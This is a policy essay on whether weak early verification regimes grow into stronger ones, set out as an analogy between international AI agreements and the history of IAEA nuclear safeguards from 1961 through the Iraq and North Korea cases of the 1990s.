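# Weak early verification as a route to stronger checks, in nuclear agreements and in AI

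## The claim that weak checks lead to stronger ones

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. States have verified nuclear agreements since the 1960s, using inspectors, seals, cameras, seismometers and satellites. In AI, verification between states still consists mostly of proposals. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to continue their talks on AI safety and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could be useful, but it would not be verification, because the government sending each notice would decide what it says.

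A further step would be to check procedures. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models train them to behave safely and test them for dangerous abilities before release. States could agree now to check that each developer carried out a set list of these steps. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that compliance with safety evaluation can be verified today or in the near future, and Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) says that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. But nobody has shown that these steps make a model safe, so an inspector could confirm every one of them and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

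Some people would start with weak checks because they think accepting them now makes stronger checks later more likely. This is the build-up claim. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a staged route to an international AI agency and expects existing structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". His model is the international regime for nuclear energy, which took decades to establish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also lays out stages, leading to a full treaty that would postpone AI far more capable than people. Historically, weak nuclear checks led to strong ones in some cases but not in others.

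### Procedures and outcomes

A procedural check tests whether a party carried out agreed steps, such as a required test or report. An outcome check tests for the result that matters. An inspector makes a procedural check by confirming that a nuclear fuel plant kept its stock records in the agreed form and filed its report on time. Analysts make an outcome check when they conclude from seismometer readings of an underground blast that a state has tested a bomb. With AI, a regulator makes a procedural check by confirming that a developer ran the biological-weapons test it had promised and filed the results before release. An outcome check would have to establish whether the model can help an amateur make such a weapon or, more broadly, whether the model is safe.

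*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws a similar line, listing the review of safety commitments and compliance records separately from the verification of how models and systems behave. The line can blur in practice, for example when a regulator reruns the developer's test and reads off the score. This checks more than paperwork, but the score is still not what anyone cares about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even where a verifier can establish that a model scores below some level on a risk test, a separate analysis is needed to show that the rule addresses the policy concern behind it.

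Today's safety training and testing are unvalidated, meaning that nobody has yet shown that they produce the results they are meant to produce. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, mentions evaluations run with a fraction of the computing power used in real deployment, and benchmarks on which models already outperform the expert graders. Work on better methods is under way, but for now a treaty that required the current ones would oblige developers to take steps of uncertain value.

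Procedural checks can still catch a cheat indirectly. Baker and colleagues note that a party in breach may refuse to cooperate, and that other parties may presume a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement can also make the refusal a violation. This works against a party with something to hide, but not against a developer that sincerely runs every required test and then releases a dangerous model.

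### Three ways in which a check can be weak

"Weak" can mean at least three different things, and the remedies differ.

A check can cover too little. An inspector may account for every gram of uranium in one reactor but have no right to inspect a second reactor that no agreement names. In AI, Belfield describes a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A dangerous model trained with less computing would fall outside the rule, and improvements in algorithms make this more likely over time. The remedy is to extend the rules to cover more reactors and models.

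A check can also allow too little access, so that a rule covers the right object but the checker cannot examine it closely. A state may have to declare all its nuclear material to inspectors and still confine them to the sites on its own list. For AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few were binding, and the parties being evaluated usually did the evaluation themselves. Despite the broad coverage, an outsider may therefore see only what the developer chose to write down.

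Finally, a check can measure something only loosely tied to what matters. The first United States–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, and one missile could carry several. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar compromise by using the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy for safety. Belfield accepts such proxies because governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Giving inspectors more access does not fix this weakness. Someone has to find out how well the measurement tracks what matters, or find a better one. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate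 task from choosing a verification method.

### How a weak check might grow

The build-up claim bundles together three mechanisms, which can succeed or fail separately.

Weak checks lead to stronger ones most directly through access. Once a state has let inspectors in, it can let them see more without reopening the argument over whether to have inspectors at all. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes some ways to arrange this. A state might exempt a limited number of sites or computing jobs from scrutiny at first, and the parties might lower the limit over the years. A state might also use a cryptographic escrow, in which it publishes a mathematical fingerprint of a document, such as a list of sensitive facilities, and reveals the document later. The fingerprint commits the state to the contents without disclosing them. The parties can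 begin with a long delay and shorten it as they become more comfortable. The paper also notes that an escrowed document may contain a lie that nobody discovers until the state has to reveal it.

Institutions are the slower mechanism. An agency with a small job still needs staff, laboratories, a budget and a legal forum for arguing over what the rules mean, and it still has them when the job grows. For example, five states that already have nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear activities, inspect some of their civil plants. These inspections do little to prevent new bombs, but IAEA (2007) gives them two purposes: to give inspectors experience at advanced facilities, and to show that these states get no commercial advantage from escaping inspection. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) advises the AI field to prepare technical work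 now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse process in nuclear arms control, where future negotiators risk losing capacity while progress stalls. Of the three mechanisms, institutions also have the best chance of fixing a loosely tied measurement, because a laboratory that runs tests for years may learn which of them predict anything.

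Weak checks may also lead to stronger ones by building habits of reporting, hosting visits and settling disputes. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) gives the example of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. These have become widespread among frontier companies since 2019, and Krawec compares them to a scheme under which states voluntarily tell the IAEA more than they have to. But such habits do not last on their own. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles included inspections and a standing commission for disputes, yet it collapsed in 2019 after each side had accused the other of breaking it and the commission could not resolve the matter.

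Some of the evidence that supporters cite is about effective verification rather than weak checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that effective verification could be a catalyst for agreements, and Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty possible. This evidence supports spending on research, but it does not show that a check that barely works would have the same effect.

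### Two rival predictions

One rival prediction is that the weak regime stays weak. A party that accepted a check because it was undemanding has a reason to keep it that way. Harack and colleagues expect AI companies to resist by lobbying, moving their supply chains, and adjusting products to fall outside the rules. Their example is NVIDIA, which designed new chips for the Chinese market after the United States limited what it could sell there. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's frontier AI law first published with the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act prematurely and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they delay.

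The weak regime may instead take the place of a stronger one that states would otherwise have adopted. That possibility is worse for the claim that weak checks lead to stronger ones than the first rival explanation. Krawec, who favours voluntary reporting by AI developers, also expects that some would report to avoid further regulation. If that works, system cards that look like a useful habit will have helped to prevent a binding rule.

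The nuclear test ban of 1963 shows how hard it is to tell whether a weaker agreement displaces a stronger one. As Mayhew and colleagues recount, the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side monitored with its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, known as national technical means. Underground testing remained legal, and no global treaty against it opened for signature until 1996. The partial ban may have prevented a full one by reducing the pressure for it, or a full ban may never have been achievable in 1963, in which case the partial ban did not displace it.

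Insisting on strong checks from the start also has a discouraging record. In 1946 an American advisory board warned that inspection of otherwise uncontrolled national programmes "will not be an adequate safeguard". The United States took a more ambitious plan to a new United Nations commission, whose members debated until 1949 where inspectors could go and what they could measure. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the commission stopped working. The inspection system that states eventually built started much more modestly.

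The fact that a verification regime grew stronger does not by itself confirm that weak checks lead to stronger ones. States may adopt stronger checks after a scandal or a war, and might have done so even if no weaker regime had existed. The claim gains support only where the weak regime's inspectors, laboratories, legal powers or habits contributed to the stronger one.

### What nuclear checks measure

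The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civil uses of nuclear energy and applies safeguards, which are measures for detecting the diversion of nuclear material or technology to weapons. Its main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and had about 190 parties by 2007. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Earlier agreements, under the document INFCIRC/66, applied only to named facilities and materials. The NPT introduced agreements under INFCIRC/153, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

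Inspectors track nuclear material because a bomb needs a substance that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a typical weapon. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the used fuel. The same kinds of plant can therefore supply a power station or a weapons programme. The IAEA compares its method to financial accounting. Operators report their stocks and flows through their governments, and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

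A test ban forbids setting off nuclear explosions, but not possessing nuclear weapons or producing material for them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. Its International Monitoring System is a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories for detecting them.

The parallel with AI is only partial because neither nuclear regime moved from a purely procedural check to a pure outcome check. Safeguards combined the two from the beginning, since inspectors both examined records and measured material. Later changes were mainly to how much the safeguards covered and how much access inspectors had. The test-monitoring network targeted the outcome from the outset. The nuclear record therefore provides much more evidence about narrow coverage and limited access than about measurements loosely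 tied to the outcome of interest. Physicists knew by 1945 that plutonium and highly enriched uranium could make a bomb, so inspectors have never had to establish this. Inspectors who began with today's AI safety procedures would be checking steps whose connection to safety is still a research question.

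## Nuclear safeguards from single facilities to whole countries, 1961 to 1990

In the 1950s countries that exported reactors and uranium made their customers promise to use them only for peaceful purposes, and some exporters sent inspectors to check. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces the IAEA's methods to these visits, during which inspectors audited the customer's records, measured the material and took samples home for analysis. The IAEA gradually took over the inspections. In its first case, in 1959, it supplied Canadian uranium to JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor, and wrote procedures for that reactor alone.

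Expectations for inspections were low. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, hearings in the United States Congress in 1957 and 1958 established that up to a tenth of nuclear fuel production could easily go unaccounted for even under strict inspections.

### Small reactors first

In January 1961 the IAEA's governing board approved the first standing safeguards rules. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), or INFCIRC/26, covered reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, the nuclear material they used and produced, and small research facilities. The rules applied only where the IAEA had supplied or substantially assisted a project, or where states had asked for inspection. They did not cover mines, ore-processing plants or the smallest reactors.

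The state had to keep records for two years, report on each reactor about twice a year, and notify the IAEA within 48 hours if material went missing. Inspectors could look over the reactor, audit the records, test the instruments and measure the material. The maximum number of routine inspections a year rose with the amount of plutonium (or its equivalent) a reactor used or could produce annually, from none for a kilogram or less to six at the top of the scale, 25 to 30 kilograms. The IAEA aimed to visit often enough that the measurement error between visits would not exceed 0.2 kilograms of plutonium.

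An IAEA record of the negotiations shows that Britain had complained that the draft left too many questions for the board to settle case by case. The board adopted the rules anyway and committed itself to a general review after two years. Inspectors started work in 1962 in Japan, Finland and the Congo, and at four reactors that the United States had volunteered. According to the IAEA, one of the four was a power plant at Piqua, Ohio.

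### Following the material

The rules soon proved too narrow. More countries were starting nuclear programmes, usually with a research reactor, and some went on to build power reactors or make their own fuel. Exporting states also wanted the IAEA to take over inspections under their bilateral agreements. The board extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964 and replaced them with INFCIRC/66 in 1965. It provisionally approved the revision without dissent, according to Willrich's legal commentary on the system. The board added reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966, and plants that convert uranium or make fuel in 1968.

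The extended text, *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), applied safeguards to nuclear material as it moved between facilities. If a state bought safeguarded uranium and used it as fuel in a reactor of its own design, the resulting plutonium also came under safeguards, and inspectors could follow it into the next plant. INFCIRC/26 had covered only the first generation of material produced in this way.

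States now filed between two and twelve reports a year for each reactor, and one a month for each reprocessing or fuel plant. They also had to submit the design of a new plant early, so that the IAEA could check that it would be able to inspect the plant effectively. The IAEA could make more routine inspections at reactors with more nuclear material, up to twelve a year. Above 60 "effective kilograms", inspectors had a right of access at all times. For reprocessing and fuel plants, that threshold was five. The effective kilogram roughly reflects how useful material is for a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the IAEA multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms enriched to 10 per cent also count as one.

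Inspectors had generous access to whatever an agreement covered, but coverage was the weak point. Each agreement applied only to particular facilities or materials (hence the term "item-specific safeguards"), so a state could lawfully run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. Some plants were under safeguards only because they were handling safeguarded material, and inspectors lost their rights there when the material left. Older agreements stayed under the 1961 rules unless every party asked for the new ones.

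The years from 1961 to 1968 fit the build-up claim fairly well. The IAEA's board began with rules for small reactors and extended them four times, without a new treaty and with little apparent opposition. The review clause gave it a regular occasion to do so. But the board could only widen what the IAEA was ready to inspect, and each state still had to agree to the inspections. Many agreed because an exporter had made inspection a condition of supply. Exporters had that leverage because they controlled the supply of reactors and fuel, and they would have had it whether or not the first inspections had gone well.

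### How inspectors account for material

The basic method is much the same under all these agreements. The operator divides a plant into "material balance areas" and records everything that enters or leaves each one. Periodically, staff stop work, gather up the material and measure what is there. They then compare the result with the books:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

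Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. According to its records, 600 should remain. If staff find only 560, 40 kilograms are unaccounted for. The missing plutonium may be stuck in pipes or lost in waste, or it may never have existed, because someone overestimated a delivery. Someone may also have diverted it to make weapons.

To check the operator's figures, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh containers, measure the material's radiation, and send samples to a laboratory. Checking is easier at most reactors because the fuel comes in separate assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify. They can also look into the storage pool for the blue Cherenkov glow that used fuel produces under water.

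Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. After checking a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open and restore without leaving signs. If the seal and the container are intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement is still valid. Cameras do a similar job where a seal is impractical, for example by recording whether anyone has lifted fuel out of a pool. If a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, inspectors know where to measure again, although neither proves that anyone has diverted material.

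The IAEA designs these checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, and of plutonium in used fuel within three months.

Some critics think the IAEA's quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American non-proliferation research group NPEC, includes estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon needs 3 to 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. The IAEA's figure is higher partly because it allows for losses in processing.

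### What the accounts can miss at a large plant

The 8-kilogram target is hard to meet through accountancy at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the measurement uncertainty is 1 per cent, the annual balance has a standard error of 80 kilograms. A shortfall of 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs, would be well within the normal range of error.

The IAEA has to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If it accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is missing, it must set the threshold about 1.65 standard errors above zero, or 132 kilograms. A state that took exactly 132 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide some of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard errors larger, or 264 kilograms in total, which is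 enough for 33 bombs. If the state took only 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

These numbers are close to those for a real plant. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the smallest detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho reprocessing plant would be 246 kilograms (cited in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

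More frequent stocktaking helps. If the plant took stock every month and the error stayed at 1 per cent of the material handled, the smallest detectable loss in any one month would fall to about 22 kilograms. A state could still avoid detection by taking less than that each month. Bunn, in *International Safeguards*, lists frequent partial inventories and heavy use of seals and cameras among the extra measures that inspectors use at such plants, but notes that their effectiveness is hard to quantify.

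A plant at Tokai in Japan began making plutonium fuel in 1988, and powder soon built up inside the equipment. By 1994, Lyman reports, 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for. The operator's instruments measured the residue too inaccurately to rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work chambers and recover the powder, but the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kilograms.

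The IAEA's experience only partly supports the hope that an institution will improve its measurements through practice. The agency developed better instruments, but the plants grew faster than the instruments improved. In 1961 it had planned for errors of 0.2 kilograms between visits, and the standard error in the example is 400 times as large. For some years it also used a looser target based on what accountancy at each plant could realistically detect, but its 1991 inspection criteria no longer mentioned that target. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but thinks it could also have been a way to hide how poor the measurements were.

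### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

The push for a treaty began before the IAEA had inspected anything. Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in October 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate draft treaties in 1965 and identical ones in August 1967, but the identical drafts left the article on safeguards blank. By June 1968 negotiators had filled it in with a requirement for safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material.

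Mexico had already asked the IAEA to inspect all its nuclear activities, after 21 Latin American states signed a regional treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967. The agreement came into force in September 1968 and used the existing item-specific rules, INFCIRC/66. A willing state could therefore use those rules to cover the whole country, but Mexico had no reason to do so before the treaty.

For the NPT the IAEA wrote a new model agreement. A committee of nearly 50 states began work in June 1970 and finished in March 1971, after 82 meetings. The result was INFCIRC/153, or *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Agreements based on it provide for comprehensive safeguards. The state must set up a national accounting system and give the IAEA an initial report on all the material that safeguards cover. After that it reports changes in its stocks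 within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen, and sends a material balance after each physical stocktaking. It must also provide design information for each plant and keep records for five years. (States with very little nuclear material could sign a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of these procedures.)

The procedures do not cover mining or ore processing, and a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. No state had done so by 2020, according to Carlson and colleagues.

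Carlson and colleagues say that the committee took much of its practical approach from the first decade of inspections, under INFCIRC/26 and INFCIRC/66, including its definition of a facility and its rules for exempting material. By 1969 the IAEA had trained inspectors and tested ways of measuring fresh fuel, identifying used fuel and monitoring the machines that refuel a running reactor. Some member states that had doubted such a system was feasible had become more confident. Carlson and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that the NPT's drafters applied safeguards to nuclear material in particular because that was what the IAEA could verify at the time. If they are right, the early inspections also influenced the treaty.

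However, both the duty to declare everything and the political will behind it came from the treaty. States wanted the NPT because they feared that more countries would get the bomb. Nothing in the record suggests that hosting inspectors at one reactor made states want them at every reactor. The early system most likely made the NPT easier to verify, and perhaps quicker to put into practice. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had started its own inspections before the IAEA did, so the IAEA system was not the only possible foundation. Still, negotiators who had to fill in a blank article in 1967 could point to an international inspectorate already working in several countries, which their predecessors in 1946 could not.

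The new duties led governments and the IAEA to expand their capacity for safeguards in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments passed laws and created national offices to track their material. The IAEA ran its own analytical laboratory, organised a network of national ones, opened regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo, and began to report each year on the results and problems of its inspections. Some of this was slow. The European Commission (1979) describes "lengthy and difficult discussions" between Euratom and the IAEA over the detailed rules for their joint work. Because this growth followed a binding obligation on whole countries, it is better evidence of how a strong mandate affects an inspectorate than of how a weak one does.

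### Wider coverage, narrower access

INFCIRC/153 covered far more than INFCIRC/66, but it gave inspectors less freedom inside each plant. On routine inspections they may go only to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance. They may also examine the accounting and operating records. A strategic point might be a measuring station that material passes through, or a door covered by a camera.

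The agreement also caps the amount of inspection. Each reactor may receive up to 50 inspector-days a year, whereas INFCIRC/66 had allowed access at all times to any power reactor of ordinary size. For a plutonium plant, the yearly cap in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of its annual throughput or its stock, whichever is larger, measured in effective kilograms. The plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year could therefore receive about 2,680 inspector-days, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year, so the cap hardly matters there. The limits on reactor inspections and on where inspectors may go matter more.

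States also gained the right to approve each IAEA inspector, and they can object without giving a reason. Bunn writes that before 1991 Iraq accepted almost no inspectors except those from Eastern Europe, whom it considered more sympathetic.

Bunn describes INFCIRC/153 as a compromise. The states that wanted intrusive inspections, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, were largely those that would not have to undergo them. The states on the other side wanted to protect their civil nuclear industries from interference, at a time when many governments expected nuclear power to become central to their economies. The text repeatedly requires the IAEA to avoid hampering development and to ask for as little information as it can.

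Earlier experience probably helped these states to write the limits. INFCIRC/26 and INFCIRC/66 already required the IAEA to keep inspections to a minimum and to protect commercial secrets. By 1970 industrial states knew what inspectors did in a plant and could bargain over particular rooms and numbers of days. They might have wanted limits without that decade of practice, but they would have found it harder to be so precise. The pressure continued after 1971. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, Larrimore recalls from his time at the IAEA that in the 1990s states with large nuclear programmes felt they were getting too many inspections and pressed for more efficiency.

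This complicates the build-up claim. Repeated visits can make a state more comfortable with inspectors, but the state also learns which parts of inspection it would like to restrict. In 1971 the participants gave up some access at each site in exchange for coverage of the whole country. That was probably a good trade for preventing the spread of weapons, since inspectors with unlimited access to one reactor still learn nothing about a neighboring one. But measured only by access to a given plant, the checks became weaker.

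### Material that nobody declared

INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Read literally, this includes material that the state has failed to declare. If the information from the state and from routine inspections is inadequate, the IAEA may look for such material by seeking a special inspection, even at a place the state has never mentioned. It must first consult the state and get its agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration, and in an urgent case the board can call on the state to act without delay.

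People who knew the system well disagreed about how far these powers went. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. The United States government then commissioned a study of the negotiations to establish what the drafters had intended, and the study was completed in 1984. Bunn believes that the IAEA in principle had authority for virtually any inspection it needed. He adds that his father, George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT, was among those who argued that the existing powers were very broad.

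In practice, the narrow reading prevailed. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* describes inspections before 1991 as essentially plant-by-plant checks on the accuracy of states' accounts. According to Bunn, member states strongly discouraged the IAEA from looking elsewhere, and it "essentially never" asked for special inspections.

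The IAEA's planners assumed that a state making weapons would have secret plants, and they set the deadlines for detecting a loss of material with this in mind. But they concentrated on secret plants that took material from declared ones or sent material to them, because inspectors might notice a discrepancy at the declared plants. They recognised that a completely separate programme would create no such discrepancy, and thought that inspectors had no practical way to find one. They also considered it politically impossible to have "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States", a phrase from the period that Carlson and colleagues quote. They expected any government whose own intelligence found something suspicious to tell the IAEA.

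Accountancy therefore worked best for checking declared material, which a state determined to cheat could leave untouched. Inspectors could report that this material was still in place while a state such as Iraq, whose hidden weapons programme came to light in 1991, worked on a bomb elsewhere. Twenty years of practice had not prepared the IAEA to use its full legal powers and, if anything, had made a special inspection look like an accusation.

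### The states that stayed under the old rules

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they never had to accept comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA still inspects particular facilities and materials there under INFCIRC/66-type agreements. It tightened the terms after 1974, when India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The older agreements prohibited any military use, which left room to argue that they allowed explosions for supposedly civil purposes. The new wording ruled out nuclear explosive devices of any kind. Again, the change came only after a shock, and it did not extend safeguards to India's other plants.

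India's later agreement (IAEA, 2008) keeps much of the 1960s system. India must send between two and twelve routine reports a year on each safeguarded reactor, as INFCIRC/66 had required. All three states have dealt with inspectors for decades, and all built nuclear weapons in facilities the inspectors had no right to enter.

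## How Iraq and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, 1991 to 1997

Iraq, a party to the NPT since 1969, was under comprehensive safeguards throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimated that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings there and at larger plants around the country. Davis and Kay put the programme's value between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

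The programme came to light because Iraq lost a war. In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council set the terms of a ceasefire in resolution 687. The resolution required Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It also required the IAEA to inspect at once, including at sites Iraq had not declared, and to destroy, remove or disable what it found. These powers went far beyond those in Iraq's safeguards agreement.

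### The inspections in Iraq

Iraq first declared that it had nothing covered by the resolution, and nine days later admitted to some nuclear material and facilities. A team of 35 arrived in mid-May. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, and someone had stripped the suspect buildings of equipment and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide the traces. The team also visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made electrical transformers, and noticed that the site had needed far more power than a transformer factory would.

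Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis dug up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that the United States used in the 1940s and later abandoned. The method sends uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply.

In June guards kept a second team out of a military camp that held the equipment. Iraq let the inspectors in three days later, after it had moved everything. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp. Two of them climbed a water tower while their colleagues argued at the gate, and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

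On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on several methods of enrichment. Eleven days later the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, according to the agency's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). In September inspectors seized documents on bomb design from two buildings in Baghdad. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days because they would not give the documents back.

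Some of the cheating had taken place in facilities that the IAEA inspected. Iraq had secretly made fuel, irradiated it in a safeguarded reactor and separated plutonium from it. Inspectors later removed 6 grams of secretly produced plutonium from the country. Routine safeguards were designed to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, a far larger amount.

Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but much of its other secret nuclear work broke no rule. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes the gaps in the rules. Inspectors had no routine access to the buildings at Tuwaitha next to the ones they inspected. Iraq did not have to report the more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate it produced. It also did not have to report workshops that made magnets or centrifuge parts, because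 they contained no nuclear material. The countries that sold it specialised equipment had no duty to tell the IAEA. Iraq could even build an enrichment plant in secret, because it did not have to report the plant until 180 days before uranium arrived.

At least one government had suspected Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about the site in 1990, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Other governments were intercepting parts bound for Iraq's secret centrifuge programme and did not tell the IAEA, although the agency's planners had counted on governments to share such information.

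### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allows 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea's did not take effect until April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material and facilities, including a small reactor at Yongbyon and a large, nearly finished reprocessing plant that it called a Radiochemical Laboratory. It said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, obtaining less than 100 grams from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

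In North Korea, the IAEA used environmental sampling, a technique it had first used in Iraq. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles of dust. Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed such particles, and cleaning rarely removes all of them. Previously, only governments' intelligence services had analysed single particles this way. At Yongbyon, inspectors wiped the sealed chambers where workers had handled plutonium. They also took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste.

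The plutonium and the waste did not match, as they should have if North Korea had separated plutonium only once, because both would have come from the same fuel. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, compared them to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere. The samples suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

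Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. By Blix's figures, a few kilograms of plutonium fit in the space of a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores near the plant. One was a building that IAEA officials had already visited. Their hosts had said it had a single storey, but photographs taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

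North Korea replied that both sites were military, and objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The IAEA had carried out only one before, in Romania, where the new government had asked for an inspection to clear up its predecessor's activities. The board looked at the photographs in a closed session and called on North Korea to open the sites without delay. Instead, North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT.

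On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) referred the matter to the Security Council, which also called for compliance, without success. In January 1994 a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing to open the two sites (Hansard, 1994). Negotiations with the United States later led to a freeze on the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision.

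The right to a special inspection therefore helped the IAEA turn a suspicion into a formal finding, but it did not get inspectors access. Only other states could put pressure on North Korea, and they chose to negotiate. A better-drafted safeguards agreement would hardly have changed that.

Even so, the IAEA had done much better in North Korea than in Iraq under the same kind of agreement. It had better techniques and more help from intelligence services, and its staff were now looking for undeclared material. The suspect sites were also next to declared plants, which made them easier to find. A good part of the failure in Iraq therefore came from how the IAEA and its members had used their powers, not only from gaps in the law.

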